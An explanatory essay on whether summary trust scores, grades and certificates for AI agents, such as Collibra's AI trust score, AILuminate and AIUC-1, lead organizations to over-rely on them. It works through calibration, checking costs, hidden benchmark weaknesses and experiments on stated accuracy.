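# Do Summary Trust Scores Make Organizations Over-Rely on AI Agents?

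## What agent trust scores are, and what over-reliance means

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task of several steps by taking actions such as sending messages, changing records, issuing refunds or making payments. Companies and public bodies that use agents usually buy them from a vendor, and many have no staff who could test one properly. A summary trust score is a single rating that gives these buyers a quick indication of how far to trust a system. It can be a number, such as a score from 0 to 100, a grade, or a badge or certificate that a vendor either holds or lacks.

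Suppose a customer-service manager is thinking of buying an agent to handle refund requests. She cannot evaluate the agent herself, but she has seen a demonstration that went well and found a score or certificate on the vendor's website. She has to decide whether to buy the agent, what access to give it (such as reading orders or paying refunds up to some limit), and how much of its work her staff will check. The worry is that summary scores lead managers like her, and their organizations, to grant more access and do less checking than the agent's reliability warrants.

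### The summaries on offer

A vendor's software computes a composite score by averaging several measures. Collibra, whose software catalogs a customer's data and AI systems, calculates one for every agent in the catalog. According to Collibra's *AI trust score*, the score for a particular version of an agent is a weighted average of four factors, each rated from 0 to 100. Documentation depends on whether the agent's entry has an owner, has a description, and is linked to a business use. Passing all three checks earns 100 points, and passing two earns 60. Lifecycle progress measures how many stages of the customer's own approval process the agent has gone through. Data integrity depends on whether the catalog links the agent to the data it uses, and on a check for personal-data classifications. Only operational health draws on what the agent has done. It is the share of monitoring checks the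 agent passed over the past seven days, and the software leaves it out of the average when there are no monitoring data or the customer has switched monitoring off.

Under that last rule, switching off monitoring can raise an agent's score. Suppose the four factors carry equal weight, and an agent gets 100 points on each of the first three but passes only 40 percent of its monitoring checks. Its score is 85. If the customer switches the monitoring off, the score rises to 100. Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings* explains that administrators can also change the weights, so an 85 at one company may not mean the same thing as an 85 at another. On its product page, also titled *AI trust score*, Collibra promises "instant insight into the reliability and risk level of each AI asset." Its description of the factors includes no statement of what the score does not guarantee. Good records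 are useful, but the manager can learn little from them about how often the agent refunds the wrong customer.

Other composite scores rely more on tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, grades AI models from A to F in a system called RiskRubric. It runs more than 1,000 prompts on each model to test reliability and more than 200 meant to provoke bad behavior, and it also reviews published documentation. The Alliance later removed the vendor's reputation from the formula, where it had counted for 5 percent, and added a measure of whether a service stays within its scope, which counts for 16 percent. Such a revision can change a model's grade even if the model hasn't changed.

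Designers of composites also disagree about whether to average at all. Future AGI's *Trust score*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, contains the warning that a total of 0.85 can include a "catastrophic" 0.3 on one component. Red Hat's engineers took a stricter line with their testing tool AgentTrust. In Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), a single use of a tool that the agent never declared sets the entire score to zero. The same lapse might therefore cost an agent a few points under one scheme and all of them under another. (Some products go further and let the number set the agent's permissions, as in KavachOS's *Trust scoring*.)

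In a graded benchmark, an outside body gives many systems the same test and grades them on one scale. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and researchers, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. MLCommons says it gives a system prompts about hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, records the responses, and uses other AI models to count how many break the benchmark's rules. The system then gets one of five grades overall and one for each hazard.

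Four of the five grades are relative to a reference system built from accessible models. These models are small by current standards, with fewer than 15 billion parameters according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The right-hand column below shows the grades for a hypothetical case in which 2 percent of the reference system's responses break the rules.

| Grade | Rule-breaking responses | If the reference rate is 2% |
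|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | From half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Above one and a half times the reference rate | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Poor | Above three times the reference rate | Over 6% |

Two systems graded "Good" can thus differ threefold in how often they break the rules, and a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell how often either one does. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons defended the grades as "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with." According to the same article, MLCommons acknowledged at launch that the benchmark covered only English, tested one prompt and one response at a time, and did not measure safety in absolute terms. The benchmark's terms of use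 disclaim any warranty or guarantee.

For someone buying an agent, the most important limitation is that the benchmark tests only single responses. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, but an agent works, and makes many of its mistakes, over a series of steps. A refund agent built on a model with an excellent grade could still refund the wrong order, because the benchmark didn't test the model on looking up orders or making payments.

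AIUC-1 is a certificate for the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC described the scheme in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators. External auditors accredited by AIUC examine the vendor's controls. AIUC runs periodic technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The requirements in the July 15, 2026 release range from limits on the data an agent may access to written plans for handling failures. Some require outside testing at least every three months, including tests of whether the agent can take unauthorized actions with its tools.

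Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited, describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the vendor close them before running the technical tests. The process produces a certificate and a supporting audit report. A vendor can hold the certificate without having adopted every safeguard in the standard. For example, human approval before sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so our manager cannot infer from the certificate that the agent will seek human approval before it pays a refund.

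AIUC says in the submission that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, that the institution using the agent remains accountable, and that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for, institutional and supervisory judgment." It adds that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a company properly controls the agent it built on that model. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells a customer-service agent, likewise calls the scheme "an assurance mechanism, not a blanket guarantee."

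Sales material can leave a stronger impression. BSI, the British standards and certification firm, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that organizations can use the certificate to demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment." The manager could take this as close to an answer to her question, but the certificate cannot provide one for a deployment nobody has examined. Security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses which agent to submit and which tools and data flows the audit covers. He advises buyers to find out exactly which configuration the auditor looked at, since it may differ from the one they plan to use.

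### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Whether any of these summaries cause over-reliance depends on three things that people often confuse in everyday speech: trustworthiness, trust, and reliance. Trustworthiness is how reliably the agent does what its user needs in a given use. If the refund agent decides 97 of every 100 ordinary claims correctly, that is its trustworthiness for ordinary claims, whatever anyone thinks of it. Trust is what a person believes or feels about that reliability. Reliance is what people do, which here means accepting the agent's decisions or letting it act without a check.

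Researchers studying how people work with automated systems made these distinctions long before AI agents were on the market. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed work on trust from psychology, sociology and engineering. They treated trust as an attitude in which a person expects another party, human or machine, to further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. They adopted a framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Circumstances often keep people from using a system they trust. An operator may lack the time to switch it on, or find that using it isn't worth the effort.

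How much a manager trusts an agent can differ from how much they rely on it. A manager with 4,000 unanswered claims may let an agent process them while doubting its work, and another may trust an agent completely but still have every payment reviewed because the company's auditors require it. A survey of how much managers trust an agent is therefore weak evidence of how much they rely on it. In an organization, trust and reliance may even involve different people. One person reads the score and approves the purchase, and someone else works through the queue and decides which cases to open. An organization's settings and records, such as the agent's spending limit and the share of cases staff review, are better evidence of its reliance.

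Over-reliance means relying on a system when checking it, or doing without it, would have a better expected result. It depends on the expected result rather than the actual one. If an agent errs once in 10,000 cases and the error does little harm, a company that stops checking and then suffers that error has been unlucky but may still have made the right decision. A company that leaves a poor agent unchecked for a month has over-relied on it even if, by luck, nothing goes wrong. The next section covers how the resources used for checking affect the expected result.

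### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two opposite errors "misuse" and "disuse", terms that many later researchers use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can result in poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. With a refund agent, misuse might be a supervisor approving 200 payments without opening any of them, although the agent often misreads partial returns. It would be disuse if her staff redid by hand the simple claims that the agent almost never gets wrong.

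People over-relied and under-relied on automation long before AI agents existed. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers have often failed to consider how rare the event is that the alarm is meant to detect. Suppose an agent screens invoices for fraud, and one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the agent catches every fraud but also flags 2 percent of honest invoices, then out of 1,000 invoices it flags one fraud and about 20 honest ones. Staff who find nothing wrong with 20 out of 21 flagged invoices will probably stop checking them, even though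 the agent has never missed a fraud. A summary score that gave staff more confidence in the flags could help here.

Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people around it. For example, a company might put in an agent, cut its review team from twelve people to two, and expect those two to catch the agent's errors. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse among the remaining staff, so the concept is useful for studying organizations. A reviewer who misses an error may be doing as well as anyone could in a job that someone else designed around a score.

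### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Misuse and disuse are kinds of behavior. Lee and See use three measures to describe how well a person's trust fits the system.

Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. If the manager believes that the refund agent gets 95 percent of claims right and the true figure is 80 percent, she overtrusts it by 15 percentage points.

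Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. If a company runs ten agents, five that are right 99 percent of the time and five that are right 81 percent of the time, a manager who expects 90 percent from each is correct on average but underestimates the first five by nine points and overestimates the other five by nine. All ten might hold the same certificate, and a manager with no other information would have no reason to treat them differently. Five grades allow somewhat more resolution than a pass-or-fail badge, and a score out of 100 appears to allow much more, but the finer scale helps only if differences in score reflect real differences between agents.

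Specificity concerns which part of a system a person trusts, and when. Lee and See call it functional specificity when trust differs between a system's functions. For example, an agent may answer questions about delivery dates very well but calculate partial refunds badly. A supervisor with functionally specific trust will let the answers go out and check the refunds, but a single score for the whole agent doesn't show that difference. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next. This is hard to achieve with agents because the vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, and the customer may not notice. AIUC's submission lists changes that should prompt a fresh assessment, such as a new model version, altered instructions, additional tools, higher payment limits or a different group of customers, but none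 of these immediately changes the certificate on a website.

### Why more trust is not in itself a bad sign

A high score can raise a manager's trust in an agent without causing over-reliance. Suppose a manager believes that the refund agent gets 70 percent of claims right, and a good score raises her estimate to 93 percent. If the true figure is 95 percent, the score has cut her error from 25 percentage points to 2. She may now stop rechecking simple claims, which would be a gain if those checks cost more than they save. If the true figure is 80 percent, the same score has moved her estimate from 10 points too low to 13 points too high. Her trust rises by the same amount in both cases, so a study that does not measure the agent's actual reliability can show that scores raise trust, but not whether they raise it too far.

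*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of trust in automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a state in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs. By that standard, a score that halves the misuse of bad agents but doubles the disuse of good ones has not clearly helped. A score that slightly increases misuse may still be worth having if it eliminates a lot of pointless checking. How to weigh misuse against disuse depends on the stakes. An organization whose agents make payments will care more about misuse than one whose agents draft meeting notes.

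### What to compare a score with

Whether scores cause over-reliance depends on what people would have done without them. Two alternatives are worth testing, and they can lead to different conclusions.

One approach is to compare managers who see a score with managers who don't. Managers without a score still have the vendor's demonstration, the brand, the price and whatever a colleague told them. Some will be too trusting and others too wary, and a rough score could improve both groups' judgment. The comparison needs reliable agents as well as unreliable ones. Suppose that without a certificate, 40 of 100 managers would let a reliable agent work unchecked, and 30 of 100 would do the same with an unreliable one. Both agents then get the same certificate, and the figures rise to 80 and 70. The certificate has led 40 more managers to a good decision about the reliable agent and 40 more to a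 bad decision about the unreliable one. If the figures had instead moved to 80 and 20, the certificate would have helped managers tell the agents apart. A study of only the unreliable agent would miss the benefit in the first case, and a study of only the reliable agent could not distinguish the two cases.

The other comparison, between a score and a fuller report on the same tests, isolates the effect of condensing the results. The report might give success rates by type of task, describe the worst failures and state which version of the agent the testers used. The tests must be the same because otherwise the group given the report would also have better evidence. This choice arises in practice with all three products above, since Collibra's total comes with factor scores, AILuminate's overall grade comes with a grade for each hazard, and an AIUC-1 certificate has an audit report behind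 it. The fuller report may not work better, because a busy manager may not read 40 pages or may take their length as a sign of quality. She could then rely on the agent just as much and understand it no better.

A score might help buyers more than no information but less than a report. That result would give a regulator no good reason to ban scores, but it would be a reason to require that buyers get the details along with them. If scores turned out to be worse than no information, the case against publishing them would be much stronger.

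## What a single number leaves out

A score and the full report behind it come from the same tests, so they differ only in what the scorer left out. Much of the omitted information doesn't matter to a buyer, but some is directly relevant to deciding which of an agent's jobs need checking. A buyer who has only the score can't tell whether any of that relevant information is missing.

### Building a composite

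Designers of a composite score choose what to measure, put each measure on a common scale, assign it a weight, add up the results and often convert the total into a grade. Anything they don't measure has a weight of zero. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced a test of visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. People got 96.1 percent of the items right on average, while Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that did well on reasoning and coding leaderboards, got 3.5 percent. A company that used those leaderboards to choose the model for inspecting photographs of damaged goods might have had no warning of this weakness. Anthropic has since released two newer versions.

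A score measured against a reference point can hide differences beyond that point. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI model plays unfamiliar games and must work out the rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people who were new to the game. A score of 100 percent means that the model finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline is the median among players who completed the level, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions than that on average. A model that only matched the median on every level would also get 100 percent. The score also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5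 percent at one setting in a run that cost $38,166, and 62.7 percent at another for $26,098.

Weights matter most when systems have different strengths. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. Their main score is strict: a model has to answer a whole group correctly, every time. On that score Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 76.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra got 76.4. On reasoning and language, however, Argon led by 88.9 percent to 74.2, while on vision Terra led by 71.4 to 66.7. Vision supplies 51 of the 136 groups and reasoning and language only 18, so the overall score gives vision nearly three times the weight. With equal weight for each of the exam's four categories, Argon's lead would be 2.5 points instead of 0.2. (With only 18 groups in the reasoning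 category, some of the difference there may be chance.)

Different weights can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the same exam by 73.7 percent to 68.9, but Hydrogen leads on arithmetic and rule-following by 93.3 to 83.3. A company whose agent calculates refunds and doesn't process images might reasonably prefer the model with the lower overall score.

Adding the components lets a strength in one place make up for a weakness in another. Suppose one agent scores 100, 100 and 55 on three components and a second scores 85 on all three. Both average 85, though only the first has a serious weakness. How much that matters depends on which components each job needs. If the figures are success rates and each job needs just one of the three skills, picked at random, both agents succeed 85 percent of the time. If each job needs all three in turn, and failures are independent,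 the first agent finishes 55 percent of jobs and the second finishes 61 percent. And if the 55 is for keeping customers' data private, strength in the other two components won't make up for it. A designer concerned about this can publish the lowest component, which would be 55 for the first agent and 85 for the second, or use a geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), which gives 82 and 85. Red Hat has a stricter rule, under which one undeclared tool sets the whole score to zero.

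Converting a total score into grades hides differences within a grade, as AILuminate's grades do, and exaggerates small differences between scores on either side of a cutoff. If a B started at 75 percent on Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.1 Terra would get a B with 76.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 a C with 73.7, although the margin of error on each score is about seven points. The C would also depend on Kelly and colleagues' decision to count refusals as failures, which they made on the grounds that a model shouldn't refuse harmless, basic tasks. If they had counted refusals and other non-answers as correct, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored 76.9 and earned a B.

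### When a check is worth its cost

How much these losses matter depends on the decision. An organization running an agent often has to decide whether someone should check an action before it goes through. If a check catches every error, skipping the check makes sense only if the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error is less than the cost of a check.

Suppose a refund agent gets 98 percent of its jobs right. On 95 percent of jobs, the refund is small, an error costs $20, and the agent gets 99 percent of them right. On the other 5 percent, an error costs $2,000, and the agent gets only 79 percent of them right. Checking a job costs $3.

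| Jobs | Share of jobs | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected loss per unchecked job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 1% | $20 | $0.20 |
| Large | 5% | 21% | $2,000 | $420 |
| All, using averages | 100% | 2% | $119 | $2.38 |

A manager who works from the averages compares an expected loss of $2.38 per job with $3 for a check and concludes that she shouldn't check anything. Over 1,000 jobs, the agent then makes 9.5 errors on small jobs, costing $190, and 10.5 on large ones, costing $21,000, for a total of $21,190. If her staff had checked only the 50 large jobs, the checks would have cost $150 and the errors on small jobs $190, for a total of $340. Even checking every job would have cost only $3,000.

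The averages lead her to underestimate the loss because errors are most common where they cost most. A mistake would cost $119 on average across all jobs, but this agent's mistakes cost about $1,060 on average because more than half of them are on large refunds. At a 2 percent error rate, the true loss is $21.19 a job, about nine times what she expected.

She could have avoided this mistake knowing only the 98 percent figure. She can see from her own records which refunds are large, and 2 percent of $2,000 is $40, well above $3. So she would have checked the large refunds even without knowing that the agent was especially bad at them. The damage in this case came from averaging the costs, which a manager can undo herself.

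The information that a single number leaves out is harder to recover when errors cluster in a way her records don't show. Suppose every error costs $100 and the agent is again right 98 percent of the time. The expected loss is $2 a job, less than the $3 cost of a check, so she checks nothing and loses $2,000 per 1,000 jobs. But suppose the agent errs on 15.5 percent of the tenth of orders paid for with gift cards and on 0.5 percent of the rest. Checking just the gift-card orders would cost $300 and leave $450 of errors elsewhere, for a total of $750. Gift-card orders don't look risky, so she needs test results by type of order to find this out.

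Real reviewers miss some errors, so a check saves only the part of the expected loss that comes from errors they catch. This barely weakens the case for checking large refunds, since a reviewer who caught half the errors would still save $210 on average for each $3 check.

### Ideal readers and busy ones

A manager who has unlimited time and never misreads anything cannot make better decisions with the score alone than with the full results. She can work out the score from the full results and make whatever decision she would have made with it, so she will do at least as well, and sometimes better. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. He also proved the converse, that if one source of information is at least as useful as a second for every decision anyone might face, the second can be produced by merging or blurring the information in the first.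 In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning to note that coarsening the information a rational decision-maker receives can lower her expected performance but cannot raise it.

This conclusion holds only if the score contains nothing that is missing from the full results. A certificate may also reflect an auditor's view of which failures are serious. A manager who got the raw results without that view could do worse than one who saw only the certificate.

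An ideal reader also loses nothing when the missing detail wouldn't have changed her decision. For the refund agent above, the instruction "check every large refund" would be as useful to her as the whole table. But a vendor publishes one score for all its buyers, who have different jobs and different costs. For example, a buyer who uses the agent only for small refunds needs no checks.

Real managers also have to spend time reading the full results. Suppose it takes $500 of staff time to study them and work out a checking rule. A company that would otherwise check nothing and has 1,000 of these refund jobs a month would save $20,850 a month and recover the $500 within a day. A company with 10 jobs a month would save about $209 a month and need more than two months to recover it. The manager at the smaller company might sensibly settle for the score and a habit of checking anything expensive.

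Choosing among vendors makes the shortage of time worse. With eight agents to compare and one free afternoon, a manager can read perhaps one report carefully or look at all eight scores. Even rough scores might steer her away from the worst agents. She may also easily be swayed more by a vivid account of one disastrous refund than by a table of error rates, and a score with sensible weights would protect her from that mistake. None of this contradicts Blackwell, whose ideal reader needs no time or effort to read and makes no such mistakes. Only experiments can settle how often real people do better with one figure than with several.

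### Checking the right amount and checking the right things

In the refund example, the best policy is to check 5 percent of jobs, but a supervisor who checked a random 5 percent would save very little. Guo and colleagues show how to measure the difference. In their setting, a person forms an answer, sees an AI's recommendation and chooses between the two. They define reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer.

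They then compare the person's payoff, B, with two benchmarks. R is the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who makes the best use of all the information available. R<sup>m</sup> is what a rational decision-maker would get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the best occasions for it. The person's total shortfall is then the sum of two parts:

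R − B = (R − R<sup>m</sup>) + (R<sup>m</sup> − B)

The part in the first brackets is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by how much a rational decision-maker gains over always following the better of the person and the AI.

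The same split applies to the refund agent if leaving a job unchecked counts as relying on the agent. The table gives expected costs per 1,000 jobs in dollars, without the final division.

| Supervisor's policy | Total cost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the 50 large jobs | $340 | $0 | $0 |
| Check everything | $3,000 | $2,660 | $0 |
| Check 100 jobs at random | $19,371 | $140 | $18,891 |
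| Check 50 jobs at random | $20,281 | $0 | $19,941 |
| Check nothing | $21,190 | $20,850 | $0 |

A supervisor who checks 50 jobs at random costs the company nearly as much as one who checks nothing, but a company that recorded only the share of jobs its staff reviewed would conclude that she had checked exactly the right number.

There is some evidence that people lose more by misjudging which AI answers to accept than by accepting too many. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but correcting how often they followed it would have gained them very little, because nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If supervisors of agents behave similarly, a lower score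 that made them more suspicious of every job would help little, while a warning about which jobs go wrong could help a lot. However, the participants were answering test questions online, and the balance may be different for staff who review an agent's work every day.

A second reanalysis by Guo and colleagues suggests that a summary score can affect which jobs people check, as well as how much they rely on an agent, even though the score is the same for every job. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw the AI's overall accuracy, and others saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was smaller among people who saw the accuracy figure. This is probably because the participants' own confidence varied from review to review, even though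 the figure didn't. Someone who is unsure about a review and knows that the AI is usually right has a good reason to defer to it on that review. A supervisor who approves an agent's refunds without first working out her own answer has much less of her own judgment to weigh against the figure.

### One model, two setups

A component score can also hide a great deal, because it depends on how testers run the test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported ARC-AGI-3 results from two setups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in one and 70.3 percent in the other, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent and 49.8 percent.

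The setups differ in the harness, the software around a model that controls its input and memory. As ARC Prize defines them, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

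The standard harness and the adapter are both reasonable ways to run a test. OpenAI argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its models keep their reasoning when they run in ChatGPT, so a test should let them keep it too. ARC Prize replied, in effect, that the standard harness shows how models compare on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well each one does with its developer's tools. The two can rank the models differently. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, has GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. On the standard harness, by Faisal's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2 percent to 70.3 percent.

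Neither setup quite matches what the buyer of a refund agent will get, because the vendor has built its own software around the model. If that software discards the start of a long conversation, the agent may lose the customer's original request, however well the model scored with better memory. The buyer at least needs to know which setup a score came from, and that information is easily lost. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in one setup and 62.7 percent in the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both scores on the day of the launch, and that OpenAI relied on the higher one to declare that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

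A score also depends on how attempts are counted. Zeng and colleagues built their own harness and reported about 99 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used Claude Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. That is a sensible way to find out what a system can achieve, but a refund agent usually gets one attempt, and nobody tells it afterwards which of two refunds was correct.

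### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most headline accuracy figures give the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to show how much lower the figure is when a model has to be right consistently. They put each question to each model six times, then calculated single-try accuracy and the probability that four of those six runs, drawn at random, would all be correct. For each group of four similar questions, they multiplied the four probabilities together to get the chance that all 16 answers would be correct.

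Under this rule, one wrong answer can lower the score sharply. Suppose a model answers three of a group's four questions correctly on all six runs and the fourth correctly on five. Its single-try accuracy for the group is about 96 percent, but its consistency score is 33 percent, because only five of the 15 ways to draw four of the fourth question's six runs leave out the wrong answer.

The five top-ranked models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and averaged 85.8 percent on consistency. The gap between the two scores was wider for weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 percent on a single try and 63.0 percent on consistency, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 and 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore trailed by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might well think both models were good and differed only slightly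 in quality.

These error rates come from an exam containing only questions that at least one model got wrong while the exam was being designed, so they aren't error rates for ordinary work. Each item is also a single question that the model answers without tools, while an agent's job has several steps. The same arithmetic applies to those steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time, independently, and any mistake spoils the job, it will finish about 82 percent of jobs correctly.

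It also matters whether a model fails on the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try and had a 97.5 percent chance of getting the same question right four times out of four, so it mostly got a question either always right or always wrong. An organization can find such consistent failures by testing and then check those jobs. Across the 18 models, however, only about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, and a supervisor can't predict those errors from which jobs went wrong last time.

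Even a fuller report would be of limited help to a manager, because an agent can fail at one task and succeed at others nearly identical to it. The four questions in each group are nearly the same task with different names or layouts. Among the 12 best models, between 61 and 85 percent of the groups with any failure had only one question that the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly on every run. Even a table of error rates for each narrow type of task would not have identified the question that failed. A manager could learn from such a table that the agent is worse at gift-card refunds, but she may not be able to tell which of those refunds to check.

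### When the agent changes after the test

A score describes the version the testers tried. According to ARC Prize's table of results, GPT-6 appeared on September 2, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.2 on November 17. A vendor that kept up with these releases would have run its agent on three models in eleven weeks. Some of the tests behind an AIUC-1 certificate need repeating only every three months, so the vendor could adopt all three models between one test and the next.

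A customer may have no say in whether the model behind its agent changes. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their exam, so they had to leave out the older model. A company that had tested its agent on Gemini 3.5 Flash would then have been running it on a model it hadn't tested.

An old score can overstate how well a new version will perform, even though new versions usually score higher, because the new version may be better at the tester's settings but worse at the buyer's. At the highest level of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before answering, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 percent on consistency and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4. At low effort, which is a natural choice for a company trying to save money, the new model's score falls by at least 18 points, to no more than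 74 percent, while the old model's falls by only 2.5 points, to about 81 percent. A vendor could also cause a drop like this without changing the model, by lowering the effort setting to save money.

A new version may also get worse at something the tests don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected benchmark results and users' reactions after the release of GPT-6.2. The leading models tied at 62 on one composite index, at comparable settings. Yet Mowshowitz found the feedback on Astra mostly negative, because it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. This is one writer's reading of early reactions, but a manager choosing a customer-service agent would want to know about this weakness, which the tied scores don't show.

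An update can raise an agent's average accuracy on a company's own jobs and still cost the company money. Suppose a new version of the refund agent raises accuracy on small jobs from 99 to 99.9 percent but lowers it on large ones from 79 to 70 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 98 to 98.4 percent. The company that checks nothing would lose $30,019 per 1,000 jobs instead of $21,190, while costs for the one that checks every large refund would fall from $340 to $169.

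## How people act on a stated accuracy figure

A score can only mislead people who act on it, however much it leaves out. Researchers have tested how people act on the simplest kind of score, a model's stated accuracy. They give participants a judgment to make, show them the model's answer, and record how often they follow it. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024. The earlier ones used small statistical models far less capable than today's agents, and in all the experiments the AI gave advice but took no actions. People may still react to a stated accuracy much as they did then, though they may now expect more of AI before they see the figure.

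People might follow a model more simply because they see an accuracy figure, whatever it is, or they might follow it more when the figure is higher, such as 90 percent rather than 60. The second effect is mostly good for buyers, because a better agent deserves more reliance. The first would be more worrying, because it would increase reliance on bad agents as well as good ones, and a vendor could gain from publishing even a poor figure.

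### The effect of seeing any figure

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that showing people an accuracy figure had a clear effect. This was the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed. In each version, 80 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged whether each of 20 reviews was genuine. They earned 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for each correct answer. Without help they were right 51.1 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The model, a simple classifier based on the words in a review, was right 87 percent of the time.

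Lai and Tan asked participants to judge whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants who saw a model's predictions without an accuracy figure were right 61.9 percent of the time, while those who also read that the model was about 87 percent accurate were right 74.6 percent of the time. Other groups saw the same predictions with false accuracy figures of 70, 60 or 50 percent. Reliance fell only a little as the figure fell, and even people who read 50 percent followed the model more often than people who saw no figure. The 50 percent figure gave them no reason to follow the model, because a coin toss would be just as accurate.

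Perhaps any added detail makes a prediction look better supported. In another version, Lai and Tan highlighted random words in each review. Participants followed 73.4 percent of the predictions, significantly more than when they saw the predictions alone.

Later experiments did not find that a low or middling figure raises reliance. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers predict, with a model's help, whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Some participants saw no accuracy figure, and others read that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate. Those who read 60 or 70 percent followed the model about as often as those who saw no figure. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*,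 asked 281 people to approve or reject loan applications with advice from an AI system. Stating that the system was 75 percent accurate made no significant difference to how often they followed it.

The findings may disagree because participants saw the model's answer at different times. Yin and He and their colleagues had participants give their own answer before they saw the model's, whereas Lai and Tan showed the prediction together with the review. People who have already chosen an answer may need a better reason to change it than a stated accuracy figure. If so, the effect of merely showing a figure is a greater risk for supervisors of agents, who usually see a proposed refund before they have formed their own view.

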